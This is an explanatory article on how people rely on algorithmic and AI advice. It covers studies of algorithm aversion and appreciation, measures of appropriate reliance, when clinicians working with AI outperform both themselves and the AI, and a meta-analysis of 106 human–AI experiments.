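
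People may also excuse human errors because they expect humans to learn from them. Participants in the 2015 studies rated human forecasters better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but worse at weighing information consistently. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments, including one on tattoo design, with 905 people in total. The preference for humans over AI shrank when people saw both improve.

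### Letting people adjust the forecast

The same researchers gave people some control over the model in three later experiments. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Participants learned that the model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and then chose whether to use its forecasts or their own.

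Only 32 per cent of people chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76 per cent among people who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and 73 per cent among those who could change half of the forecasts by any amount. People who could make changes earned more, mainly because more of them used the model.

In a second experiment, with 816 people, the size of the permitted adjustment made almost no difference. Of the people who couldn't adjust the model's forecasts, 47 per cent chose to use it. Among those who could adjust them by up to ten, five or two percentiles, the shares were 71, 71 and 68 per cent. People who could move a forecast by two percentiles moved it by only 1.3 on average.

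An adjustment that small can't correct a serious mistake by a model with an average error of 17.5. People seem to have wanted some say in the forecast more than the power to fix it. The tight limit prevents good overrides as well as bad ones. Someone who knows that a student was ill on the day of the test would need to move the forecast much further.

In the third experiment, people completed a round of forecasting with the model and then learned how accurate the forecasts had been. Those who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round. Giving people a little control can therefore keep them using a model after they learn that it makes mistakes.

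### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, then all saw the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm, and others read that it was the average of earlier participants' guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged those guesses.

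*Weight of advice* measures how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice:

$$\text{Weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final answer}-\text{first answer}}{\text{advice}-\text{first answer}}$$

Suppose someone first guesses 143 pounds and is then advised that the answer is 163. The weight they give the advice is the fraction of that 20-pound gap they move, so it is 0 if they stay at 143, 1 if they switch to 163, and 0.45 if they settle on 152. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45. Those who thought it came from other people gave it an average weight of 0.30, equivalent to a final answer of 149.

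People also gave an algorithm's advice more weight than human advice when they forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 versus 0.21) and when they predicted whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 versus 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice more weight.

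Even the people who received algorithmic advice moved less than halfway towards it. *Egocentric discounting* is the habit of giving other people's advice too little weight relative to one's own opinion. If someone receives a guess from one randomly chosen person who had the same information, the best general policy is to average it with their own guess, because the errors in the two guesses will partly cancel out. Averaging gives the advice a weight of 0.5, but people typically give it between 0.30 and 0.35.

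People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it far too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some people that their advice came from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's estimates, and others that it came from one person picked at random from those 314. People gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, but the ideal was close to 1 because the advice was an average of 314 estimates. They gave the single person's advice a weight of 0.24 when the ideal was 0.5, which is a smaller shortfall.

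### Reconciling aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) measured whether people would abandon a model after seeing its errors, while Logg and colleagues (2019) mostly measured whether people treated identical advice differently when its label changed. Participants in the 2019 studies had no record of past performance. The results agree where the conditions overlap, since people in the 2015 studies who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were about evenly divided.

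People are also more likely to reject a model in favour of their own forecast than in favour of someone else's. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task, 88 per cent of people chose the model over another participant's forecast, but in a second group only 66 per cent chose it over their own. The two groups were about equally confident in the model.

| Task | Alternative to the model | Information about the model's errors | Share choosing the model |
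|---|---|---|---|
| School tests, laboratory | Own forecasts | Average error | 32% |
| School tests, laboratory, model adjustable by up to 10 percentiles | Own forecasts | Average error | 76% |
| School tests, online | Own forecasts | Average error | 47% |
| School tests, online, model adjustable by up to 2 percentiles | Own forecasts | Average error | 68% |
| Airline passengers | Own forecast | None | 66% |
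| Airline passengers | Another person's forecast | None | 88% |

The tasks and participants differed between experiments, so only comparisons within the same experiment are reliable. The table still shows that a single figure for people's attitude to algorithms would be misleading.

Expertise can make people discount advice more. Logg and colleagues compared 70 American national security professionals with 301 online participants on geopolitical and business forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm. When it came from an algorithm, they were less accurate than the online participants, who gave it more weight.

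*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin and colleagues, combined 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants to explain when people prefer AI to humans. According to MIT Sloan, its theory is that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a human and whether the decision needs to take account of their individual circumstances. People preferred AI by about a quarter of a standard deviation when they thought it more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans by half a standard deviation. The preference for AI was stronger in people's stated attitudes than in their behaviour.

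MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents this theory as a way to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 findings. The theory can explain why people turn away from a model once its errors make it look less capable, but not why someone would bet against a model they still rate above themselves.

A newer experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared members of the American public with participants from the military academy at West Point. The public rejected correct advice from a decision-support system 45.1 per cent of the time, and the West Point group did so 44.4 per cent of the time. The study counted every such rejection as algorithm aversion, but it didn't test the same advice from a human, so it can't distinguish distrust of the algorithm from reluctance to take any advice.

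### Confidence in oneself

Another of the 2015 studies shows that self-confidence can affect people's choice of forecaster independently of their opinion of the model. All 206 participants saw how well they and the model forecast, but they were paid under different rules. People who earned a dollar for landing within 20 percentiles of the truth chose the model less often than people with stricter targets. They were more confident in their own forecasts (3.2 versus 2.7 on a five-point scale), but about as confident in the model's forecasts as the others were. The easier target was easier for the model to hit too, so it gave them no good reason to choose their own forecasts instead.

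When people saw the model err, by contrast, falling confidence in the model accounted for part of the drop in its use, while confidence in the human forecasts did not. A person can therefore reject a model because they think less of it or because they feel surer of themselves, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

Self-confidence is a poor guide when people misjudge their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied 249 people answering logical-reasoning questions with an AI's advice. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little. The researchers linked this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are poor at a task to overrate their skill. People who are poor at the task lose the most by rejecting good advice, because their own answers are the least likely to be right.

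He and colleagues then gave people a tutorial that showed them their mistakes and explained the correct answers. It made their self-assessments more accurate. Those who had overrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately afterward, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately and performed worse. The researchers suspect that learning they were better than they had thought made these people feel superior to the AI. Knowing one's own ability accurately isn't enough to decide when to defer, because the decision depends on how that ability compares with the AI's.

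### Errors on another task

If someone prefers an AI's forecast to their own on one task, the AI's performance on an unrelated task shouldn't change that preference. Economists call this principle *choice independence*. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people follow it when they delegate to an AI.

In one experiment, 611 people played farmers who had to predict how much water two fictional crops needed, using sunshine, temperature and wind speed. For the easier crop, participants received a useful rule to concentrate on wind and ignore temperature. They had to work out the harder crop for themselves. Everyone saw the AI's record on both crops over 20 past rounds and made ten practice predictions with feedback. They then made ten predictions of their own for each crop and decided each time whether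 to hand the prediction to the AI, without seeing its answer.

In the conditions compared, the AI made the best possible predictions for the easy crop. When it predicted the hard crop equally well, people delegated 46 or 52 per cent of their easy predictions, depending on how random errors occurred in the environment. When it made systematic errors on the hard crop, those shares fell to 35 and 41 per cent. Errors on the easy crop, however, could make people more willing to delegate predictions for the hard crop.

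When people have little experience with an AI, it can be sensible to treat its failure on one task as a sign of general unreliability, but here they could look up its excellent record on the easy crop. In the condition with rare but large random errors, the AI's failures on the hard crop did not significantly change people's estimates of its accuracy on the easy one, yet people still delegated 11 percentage points less. They also rated the system as a whole less reliable and less trustworthy. This suggests that a general impression of an AI can influence how much people defer to it even when their beliefs about its accuracy on the task stay much the same.

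People sometimes rely on AI well. In *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) gave people an AI's advice on classifying images obscured by visual noise, and the participants' reliance on it was close to optimal. This may be because they could see how noisy each image was, which gave them a fair idea of when their own answer was likely to be wrong. It is harder to tell from a business-school application when a prediction is likely to be wrong.

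### Causes that could make someone ignore an accurate rule

Algorithm aversion, egocentric discounting and overrating oneself all make people less willing to follow an AI. Any of them could lead someone to answer alone despite having an accurate rule that favours the AI, though egocentric discounting applies only once the person has seen the AI's advice. None explains the main result of the teaching experiment, in which workers with accurate rules handed over slightly more questions than the AI could answer correctly. Workers who were merely reluctant to defer would have handed over fewer, keeping those on which their rule predicted the AI would fail.

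The idea that people go by their self-confidence fits that result better, because they can feel unsure of their own answers whether or not the AI is likely to be right. People could also be letting the AI's performance on one topic affect how much they rely on it for another. If the AI is bad at flowers and good at geography, a worker who judged it by an overall impression would hand over too many questions about flowers and too few about geography, while the total stayed about right. But Erlei and colleagues found that people still adjusted their delegation strongly to the AI's performance on each crop, so this spillover would probably weaken an accurate rule without making it useless.

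## Seven clinical studies and the conditions for a joint gain

When a worker in the question-answering experiment pressed the button to use the AI's answer, the researchers couldn't tell what that worker would have answered alone. Studies of medical AI often avoid this problem by recording the clinician's first diagnosis, the AI's diagnosis, and the clinician's final decision after seeing the AI's. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven datasets of this kind. The clinicians read knee MRI scans, heart traces (ECGs), spinal X-rays and four sets of endoscopy videos. In three of the seven studies, their final decisions were more accurate than both their first diagnoses and the AI's.

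### Eight patterns of right and wrong

The clinician's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Campagner and colleagues write each pattern as three digits in that order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 011, for example, the clinician was wrong, the AI was right, and the clinician switched to the AI's answer. The table shows how many readings had each pattern in two of the studies.

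| Pattern | First judgement | AI | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
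| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| Total | | | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

On a yes-or-no question, the clinician and the AI initially disagree in the four patterns whose first two digits differ. In the other four, they start with the same answer, and the clinician changes it only in 110 and 001. The usual names for the patterns can be confusing because Campagner and colleagues call 011 "beneficial over-reliance" even though the clinician was right to switch.

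### Agreement is not reliance

The *agreement fraction* is the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer, and the *switch fraction* is the share of cases in which people change their first answer after seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found each measure in eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Neither measure takes into account whether the answers were correct, so, as they point out, neither shows whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

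In the knee study, the rate of agreement with the AI overstates how much the radiologists relied on it. Their final decisions matched the AI's on 1,096 readings, or 71 per cent, but on 1,029 of those the radiologist had given the same answer before seeing the AI's. Agreement was already 67 per cent before the advice, which raised it by less than four percentage points. The switch fraction, 5 per cent, gives a better idea of the AI's influence, but it doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Of the radiologists' 79 changes, 47 were from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong.

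Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that take correctness into account. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, and is the share on which the person switched to the AI's answer. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, and is the share on which the person kept their answer. With $N$ for the number of readings that have a given pattern,

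$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{N_{011}}{N_{011}+N_{010}},\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{N_{101}}{N_{101}+N_{100}}.$$

Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI began with the same answer. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves, and if they change it, they relied on neither.

| Measure | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 71% | 85% |
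| Switch fraction | 5% | 17% |
| RAIR | 46/284 = 16% | 827/1,078 = 77% |
| RSR | 202/223 = 91% | 954/1,494 = 64% |

The radiologists rarely changed their minds. They kept a right answer 91 per cent of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it (their RSR), but they also rejected 84 per cent of the AI's corrections, so the high RSR is weak evidence that they could spot its mistakes. The endoscopists accepted most of the corrections, but they also abandoned a right answer more than a third of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it.

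The two measures have to be read together, because a person can raise either one by changing their general willingness to switch. Someone who switched on a random 30 per cent of disagreements would have a RAIR of about 30 per cent and an RSR of about 70 per cent. The two add up to about 100 for anyone who switches at random, so a higher total suggests that the person can tell when to switch. The radiologists' total was 107 and the endoscopists' was 141, so the endoscopists were better at choosing when to switch, as well as more willing to do it.

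This check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. People who saw only the AI's answers had a RAIR of 30 per cent and an RSR of 72 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR to mean that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two rates add up to 102, which is about what random switching would produce. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it, RAIR rose to 39 per cent and RSR barely changed, at 69 per cent, which is a small sign that people could tell right advice from wrong. Their final decisions were still not significantly more accurate than their first answers, so this was not enough for complementarity.

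### The condition for beating both

The eight patterns also show exactly when a pair will be more accurate than either member. Write $p_{101}$ for the share of all cases with pattern 101, and so on. The final decision is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the AI is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Subtracting the second group from the first leaves the gain over the AI, and the same subtraction for the person's first answers leaves the gain over the person:

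$$\text{Gain over the AI}=(p_{101}-p_{010})+(p_{001}-p_{110})$$

$$\text{Gain over the person}=(p_{011}-p_{100})+(p_{001}-p_{110})$$

If the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with, the last bracket in each line is zero. The gain over the AI is then the share of cases in which the person rightly overrides it, minus the share in which they wrongly override it. The gain over the person is the share in which the AI corrects them, minus the share in which it misleads them. Complementarity requires both gains to be positive. Campagner and colleagues prove this result and the general version with the extra bracket. When the AI is more accurate than the person, only the first line needs checking, because a pair that beats the AI also beats the person.

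In the knee study, the count is (202 − 238) + (1 − 11) = −46 for the first line and (46 − 21) + (1 − 11) = +15 for the second. These counts match the totals, since the radiologists were right on 1,181 readings at first and 1,196 at the end, while the AI was right on 1,242. The AI's advice helped the radiologists a little, but they would have been right more often if they had accepted all its answers.

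In the colorectal study, the endoscopists went from 8,131 right answers to 8,490, and the AI had 7,715. The first line gives the gain over the AI, (954 − 251) + (245 − 173) = +775, and the second gives the gain over the endoscopists' original score, (827 − 540) + (245 − 173) = +359. Changes to answers the endoscopists and the AI had shared added 72 to each gain, so both gains would have been positive without them.

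### Three joint gains in seven studies

The next table applies the same calculation to all seven studies. The last two columns are in percentage points. "Good overrides" is the share of the clinicians' overrides that were right, counting only cases where they and the AI initially disagreed.

| Study | Clinicians first | AI | Final | RAIR | RSR | Good overrides | Gain over AI | Gain over clinicians |
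|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% | 46% | −3.0 | +1.0 |
| ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% | 41% | −3.6 | +7.1 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% | 39% | −5.6 | +4.9 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% | 49% | −0.5 | +2.6 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% | 83% | +10.4 | +9.4 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% | 59% | +4.3 | +1.6 |
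| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% | 79% | +7.3 | +3.4 |

The clinicians became more accurate in every study, so a joint gain depended on whether they also beat the AI. They did in the three studies where their first answers were already more accurate than the AI's, but not in the four where the AI was more accurate.

Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap". They argue that a strong AI can prevent a joint gain when clinicians fail to identify its particular errors, and suggest that clinicians who rely on it too much stop correcting it. The counts don't support that suggestion. In the four failures, clinicians kept between 85 and 91 per cent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. They lost far more by rejecting its corrections, of which they accepted only 16 to 41 per cent. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini reached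 a similar conclusion from six of the seven datasets. Clinicians kept their first answer in 72 per cent of disagreements on average, and disuse was more common than misuse.

A simpler explanation is that a joint gain becomes harder as the AI improves relative to the person, even if the person's behaviour stays the same. In the bleeding study, the AI was right on 1,025 of the 1,510 readings where it and the clinician first disagreed. Clinicians overrode it on 1,059 of those readings, and only 39 per cent of the overrides were right. As in the example of the 100 cases, overriding raises the score only if more than half of the overrides are right. The small-bowel study came close, at 49 per cent. If clinicians there had accepted the AI's correction on 22 of the 350 readings where they wrongly rejected it, the pair would have scored higher than either alone.

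Clinicians in the ulcerative colitis study achieved a joint gain, while the ECG readers did not, even though the colitis clinicians showed weaker signs of discrimination, with a combined RAIR and RSR of 111 compared with 127 in the ECG study. The colitis clinicians were right in most of their disagreements with the AI, so their habit of keeping their own answers did less harm.

Of the three studies with a joint gain, the spinal X-ray study is the only one where clinicians abandoned right answers they shared with the AI more often than wrong ones (16 times versus ten), a net loss of six correct readings. Clinicians using the AI still did better than either clinicians or the AI alone, because they made 45 good overrides and nine bad ones, and accepted 38 corrections while being misled five times.

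### Appropriate reliance without a joint gain

Campagner and colleagues define reliance as appropriate when RAIR and RSR are both above 50 per cent. This means that the person accepts the AI's correction more often than they reject it when their first answer is wrong and the AI is right, and keeps their answer more often than they give it up when they are right and the AI is wrong.

The ulcerative colitis study shows that a joint gain is possible even when clinicians fail the first test. They accepted only 34 per cent of the AI's corrections, but they still did better than the AI alone, because they were right to override it 494 times and wrong 345 times. They also did better than they would have without the AI, because its advice corrected 174 of their errors and led them into 141 new ones.

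Campagner and colleagues also say that appropriate reliance is not sufficient for a joint gain. None of the seven studies demonstrates this, because the only clinicians who passed both tests, the X-ray and colorectal groups, also achieved a joint gain. The made-up example of the 100 cases can demonstrate it. The person and the AI were both right on 60 cases, only the AI was right on 20, and only the person was right on ten. If the person accepts 12 of the AI's 20 corrections and keeps seven of their own ten right answers, their RAIR is 60 per cent and their RSR is 70 per cent, so they pass both tests. But their score is 60 + 12 + 7 = 79, one less than the AI's. Passing both tests doesn't guarantee a gain because the tests measure the person's choices within each kind of disagreement and don't account for how common each kind is.

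Other definitions give different answers. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as whatever level of RAIR and RSR produces complementarity, so under their definition neither can occur without the other. *Calibrating Reliance* uses a score that averaged only 28 per cent across its six studies, but the other 72 per cent of cases can include ones in which clinicians acted appropriately. When a clinician and the AI are both right from the start, and the clinician keeps the answer, the case adds to the score only if the clinician's confidence rises. A clinician who was already completely confident therefore gets no credit.

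### Simulated AIs and second readings

In at least five of the studies (knee, ECG, bleeding, small-bowel and ulcerative colitis), researchers simulated the AI's answers. This matters because a joint gain depends on which cases the AI gets wrong as well as how many. If researchers place the errors on cases that clinicians find easy, clinicians will correct them easily. A real AI might fail on the same cases that clinicians find difficult, and they would then catch fewer of its errors.

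The X-ray study produced the largest gain, but its evidence is the least reliable. Campagner and colleagues describe its AI as real, while *Calibrating Reliance* describes it as a simulation set to be 78 per cent accurate. The size of the dataset is also unclear. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 images once each would produce 84 readings, but the counts add up to 288. The counts for the knee and ECG studies also exceed what the descriptions imply, though by a smaller factor.

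That leaves the colorectal study as the best evidence from a real AI. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) had 21 endoscopists diagnose 504 videos of lesions and judged their answers against laboratory analysis of the tissue. In the first session, a medical device called GI Genius only marked where the lesion was. In the second, it also displayed a diagnosis.

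The endoscopists read each video twice, at least two weeks apart, so some of their changed answers may come from a fresh look rather than from the AI. In 1,371 cases, both the endoscopist's first answer and the AI's answer were wrong. The endoscopists got 245 of these (18 per cent) right the second time, and the AI's diagnosis can't have led them to the right answer. Radiologists in the knee study made this kind of correction once in 83 readings. Endoscopists could also answer "uncertain", which the dataset seems to count as wrong, so some of the 245 may have been "uncertain" at first.

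The endoscopists would therefore probably have made some of the corrections counted in their 77 per cent RAIR without any advice. Practice may also explain some of their 3.4-point improvement, because they all had the AI's diagnoses in their second session and nobody repeated the videos without them. But the AI clearly had some influence. Endoscopists gave up 36 per cent of their right answers when the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs and under 3 per cent when it matched. That gap seems too large to come only from the videos they disagreed on being harder.

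Reverberi and colleagues also asked the endoscopists how confident they were and how confident the AI seemed. The device's diagnosis could change from one video frame to the next, which may have helped the endoscopists judge when its diagnosis was uncertain. The researchers concluded that endoscopists weighed their own opinion and the AI's by how reliable each seemed for that lesion. That would explain why they discriminated better than the radiologists did.

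### Why no fixed rule is safe

Even if the endoscopists succeeded by comparing confidence, following whichever of the person and the AI is more confident may not work for everyone. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that this rule can do worse than either alone, even when both report their confidence accurately.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the probability that a patient is ill. Both are *calibrated*, which means that of the patients either one gives a 25% probability of being ill, 25% are ill. The table shows their estimates for nine patients.

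| Patients | Truth | Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | More confident prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ill | 2/3 | 1/4 | Healthy (AI) |
| 1 | Healthy | 2/3 | 0 | Healthy (AI) |
| 6 | Healthy | 0 | 1/4 | Healthy (doctor) |

The doctor gives three of the nine patients a two-thirds probability of being ill, and two of them are. The AI gives eight patients a one-quarter probability, and two of them are ill, so the doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Working alone, the doctor classifies eight patients correctly, while the AI classifies everyone as healthy and gets seven right. The rule also gets seven right. It follows the AI on the two ill patients, because the AI is 75 per cent sure that they are healthy and the doctor is only 67 per cent sure that they are ill.

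If we add nine more patients with the roles reversed, the doctor and the AI are each right on 15 of the 18. But following the more confident of the two gives the right answer for only 14, as does averaging their estimates and rounding the result.

Someone with a record of which pairs of estimates occurred in ill patients could do much better. Whenever one estimate is two-thirds and the other is one quarter, the patient is ill, so a rule based on that record would classify all 18 patients correctly. In another population, the same two estimates could always belong to healthy patients, and the rule would fail there.

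The theorem extends this to every fixed rule that turns the two estimates into a yes or a no. If a rule is never less accurate than the worse of the doctor and the AI, whatever the population, then apart from exact ties it must always follow the same one, unless the other is completely certain. The proof builds populations like the one above. If a rule ever goes against the doctor, it does worse than the doctor and no better than the AI in some population. If it also sometimes goes against the AI, it does worse than the AI and no better than the doctor in another. When the two populations are mixed, the rule is less accurate than both the doctor and the AI.

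Certainty is an exception because no further information can change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. An estimate of 95 per cent isn't enough, because it is accurate on average over all the patients who receive it but may be far too high for those on whom the other predictor disagrees. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one predictor make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes, much as the broken leg in Meehl's example justifies overriding the table. The guarantee holds only if "certain" predictions are never wrong, and a person can feel certain and still be wrong.

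The theorem is consistent with the three joint gains because it proves that a rule will fail in some population, but doesn't establish how often it fails in practice. The clinicians could also look at the scan again, so they had more information than the two probabilities. Campagner and colleagues make this point by letting the final decision depend on the situation as well as the two answers.

Peng and colleagues describe two conditions under which combining predictions works. The first is that the predictors err independently. Under a theorem Condorcet published in 1785, a majority vote is more accurate than any single juror if the jurors err independently and each is right more often than not. But nobody can guarantee that a doctor and an AI will err independently. The second condition is a record of how both have performed on the same cases, which shows where each is more accurate. The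 person who scored 85 in the example of the 100 cases needed this kind of knowledge to recognise the nine disagreements in which to override the AI.

A hospital can also get more information by asking a second clinician. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a second clinician reads the case whenever the first disagrees with the AI. Neither clinician sees the AI's answer, and the majority decides. Of the arrangements tested, this was the most accurate for knee MRI (87 per cent), X-rays (89 per cent) and endoscopy (85 per cent). For ECGs, showing clinicians the AI's answer along with the case was the most accurate, at 82 per cent. The second reading takes more of the clinicians' time, and some of the benefit may come simply from having a second human opinion.

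### Choosing between answers and improving on them

A second theorem seems to rule out the results in the table. Ferrario (2026) proves in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a person and an AI can never achieve complementarity if the final answer to every case is either the person's or the AI's, however well the person chooses between them.

The explanation is that the theorem uses a stricter definition. The usual one compares the pair with whichever of the two has the lower average loss. Ferrario compares it with the better of the two answers on each case, before taking the average. With $\ell$ for the loss on a single case, the two benchmarks are

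$$\min\{\text{average of }\ell_{\text{person}},\ \text{average of }\ell_{\text{AI}}\}\quad\text{and}\quad\text{average of }\min\{\ell_{\text{person}},\ell_{\text{AI}}\}.$$

The theorem follows almost immediately under Ferrario's benchmark, because choosing between two answers can't do better than always choosing the better one. In the example of the 100 cases, the usual benchmark is the AI's score of 80, and Ferrario's is 90, the score that perfect selection would achieve. The person who scores 85 by choosing well beats the usual benchmark by five points but falls five points short of Ferrario's.

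The clinical results use the average, so there is no conflict. In a similar example from Ferrario, perfect selection counts as complementary by the average benchmark but not by the stricter one. None of the seven studies would meet the stricter benchmark. On a yes-or-no question, a pair can gain on that benchmark only by rejecting a wrong answer that both members gave. In the colorectal study, this happened in 245 readings, but in 964 others the final decision was wrong even though the endoscopist's first answer, the AI's answer or both had been right.

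Numerical estimates offer more room for improvement, because an answer between two estimates can be better than both. If a person guesses that someone weighs 143 pounds, the AI says 163 and the truth is 155, the average of 153 is closer than either. Ferrario derives the best fixed weight to put on the person's estimates when the loss is the squared error. With $h$ for the person's estimate, $a$ for the AI's and $y$ for the truth, it is

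$$w=\frac{\sum (h-a)(y-a)}{\sum (h-a)^2},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. The person's estimates deserve some weight if, overall, they differ from the AI's in the direction of the truth. They can deserve it even when they are less accurate than the AI's on average. In the example of the single guess, the best weight is 0.4, which gives exactly 155.

Averaging doesn't have this advantage when the two estimates are probabilities of a yes-or-no outcome. The truth is then 0 or 1, so in any single case the average can't be closer to it than the better estimate. Across many cases, averaged probabilities can still be more accurate overall than either the person's or the AI's.

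The average is the more useful benchmark for deciding whether clinicians should be free to override an AI. A hospital could follow the AI every time, but it can't follow whichever answer is right without already knowing the diagnosis. Ferrario favours the stricter benchmark in medicine and other fields where individual errors matter, because an average gain can hide cases where the clinician or the AI was right but the final decision was wrong.

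## Pooled experiments on people, AI and the two together

Seven clinical studies, three of which found a joint gain, are too few to show how often a person and an AI together beat either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, so the results mostly concern AI used to advise people.

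### The average across 106 experiments

Some experiments measured accuracy, while others measured errors, quality or speed. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison to *Hedges' g*, which divides the difference between two averages by how much individual participants' scores vary:

$$g\approx\frac{\text{average score together}-\text{average score of the baseline}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}}$$

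The full formula also includes a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means the pair scored 2.3 points below the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The 106 experiments produced 370 of these *effect sizes*, because many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures.

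On the outcomes the researchers measured, the person and the AI together did worse on average than whichever of them did better alone in that experiment, which was the main baseline (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The AI usually helped people, and the pair did better than people alone by a *g* of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74).

Always deferring to the AI would not have avoided the loss of 0.23. On average, the pairs scored 0.30 higher than the AI alone, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. The loss is measured against whichever did better in each experiment, people or the AI. An organisation can usually find out which is better only by testing both on the same cases.

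The average is also a poor guide to any one workplace, because the results varied so much. Among the 315 effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks, the pair beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140, or 44 per cent, which is close to the three in seven among the clinical studies. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high. They found no sign of it in the comparison with the better of the person and the AI.

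### The type of task and the stronger partner

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Against the better of the two | Against people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |

In a decision task, people chose between options or gave a number. In a creation task, they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The effect of combining people with AI differed significantly between the two types, but the gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since its interval (−0.09 to 0.48) includes zero. The university's press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), made a stronger claim, that people and AI together often did better than either alone at creative work such as summarising social media posts.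 Yet in one of the pooled experiments, summaries of posts that people edited from an AI's drafts were rated 5.5 out of 7, while those written by people alone were rated 5.8 and those by the AI alone 4.7.

Whether people or the AI did better alone made a larger difference. The pair usually beat both when people were better, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, as in the clinical studies. The overall loss therefore depends partly on which experiments researchers chose to run. The AI was better in two-thirds of the comparisons, and averaging the results for the two groups, weighted by the number of comparisons in each, gives −0.21, close to the reported average. If the AI had been better in only half of the comparisons, the same calculation would give −0.04.

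Two experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong show a gain and a loss. Both used the same design, and the AI was 73 per cent accurate in each. On bird pictures, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and people with the AI 90 per cent, a joint gain. On hotel reviews that might be fake, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and people with the AI 69 per cent. The advice helped, but they would have scored four points higher by accepting all of it.

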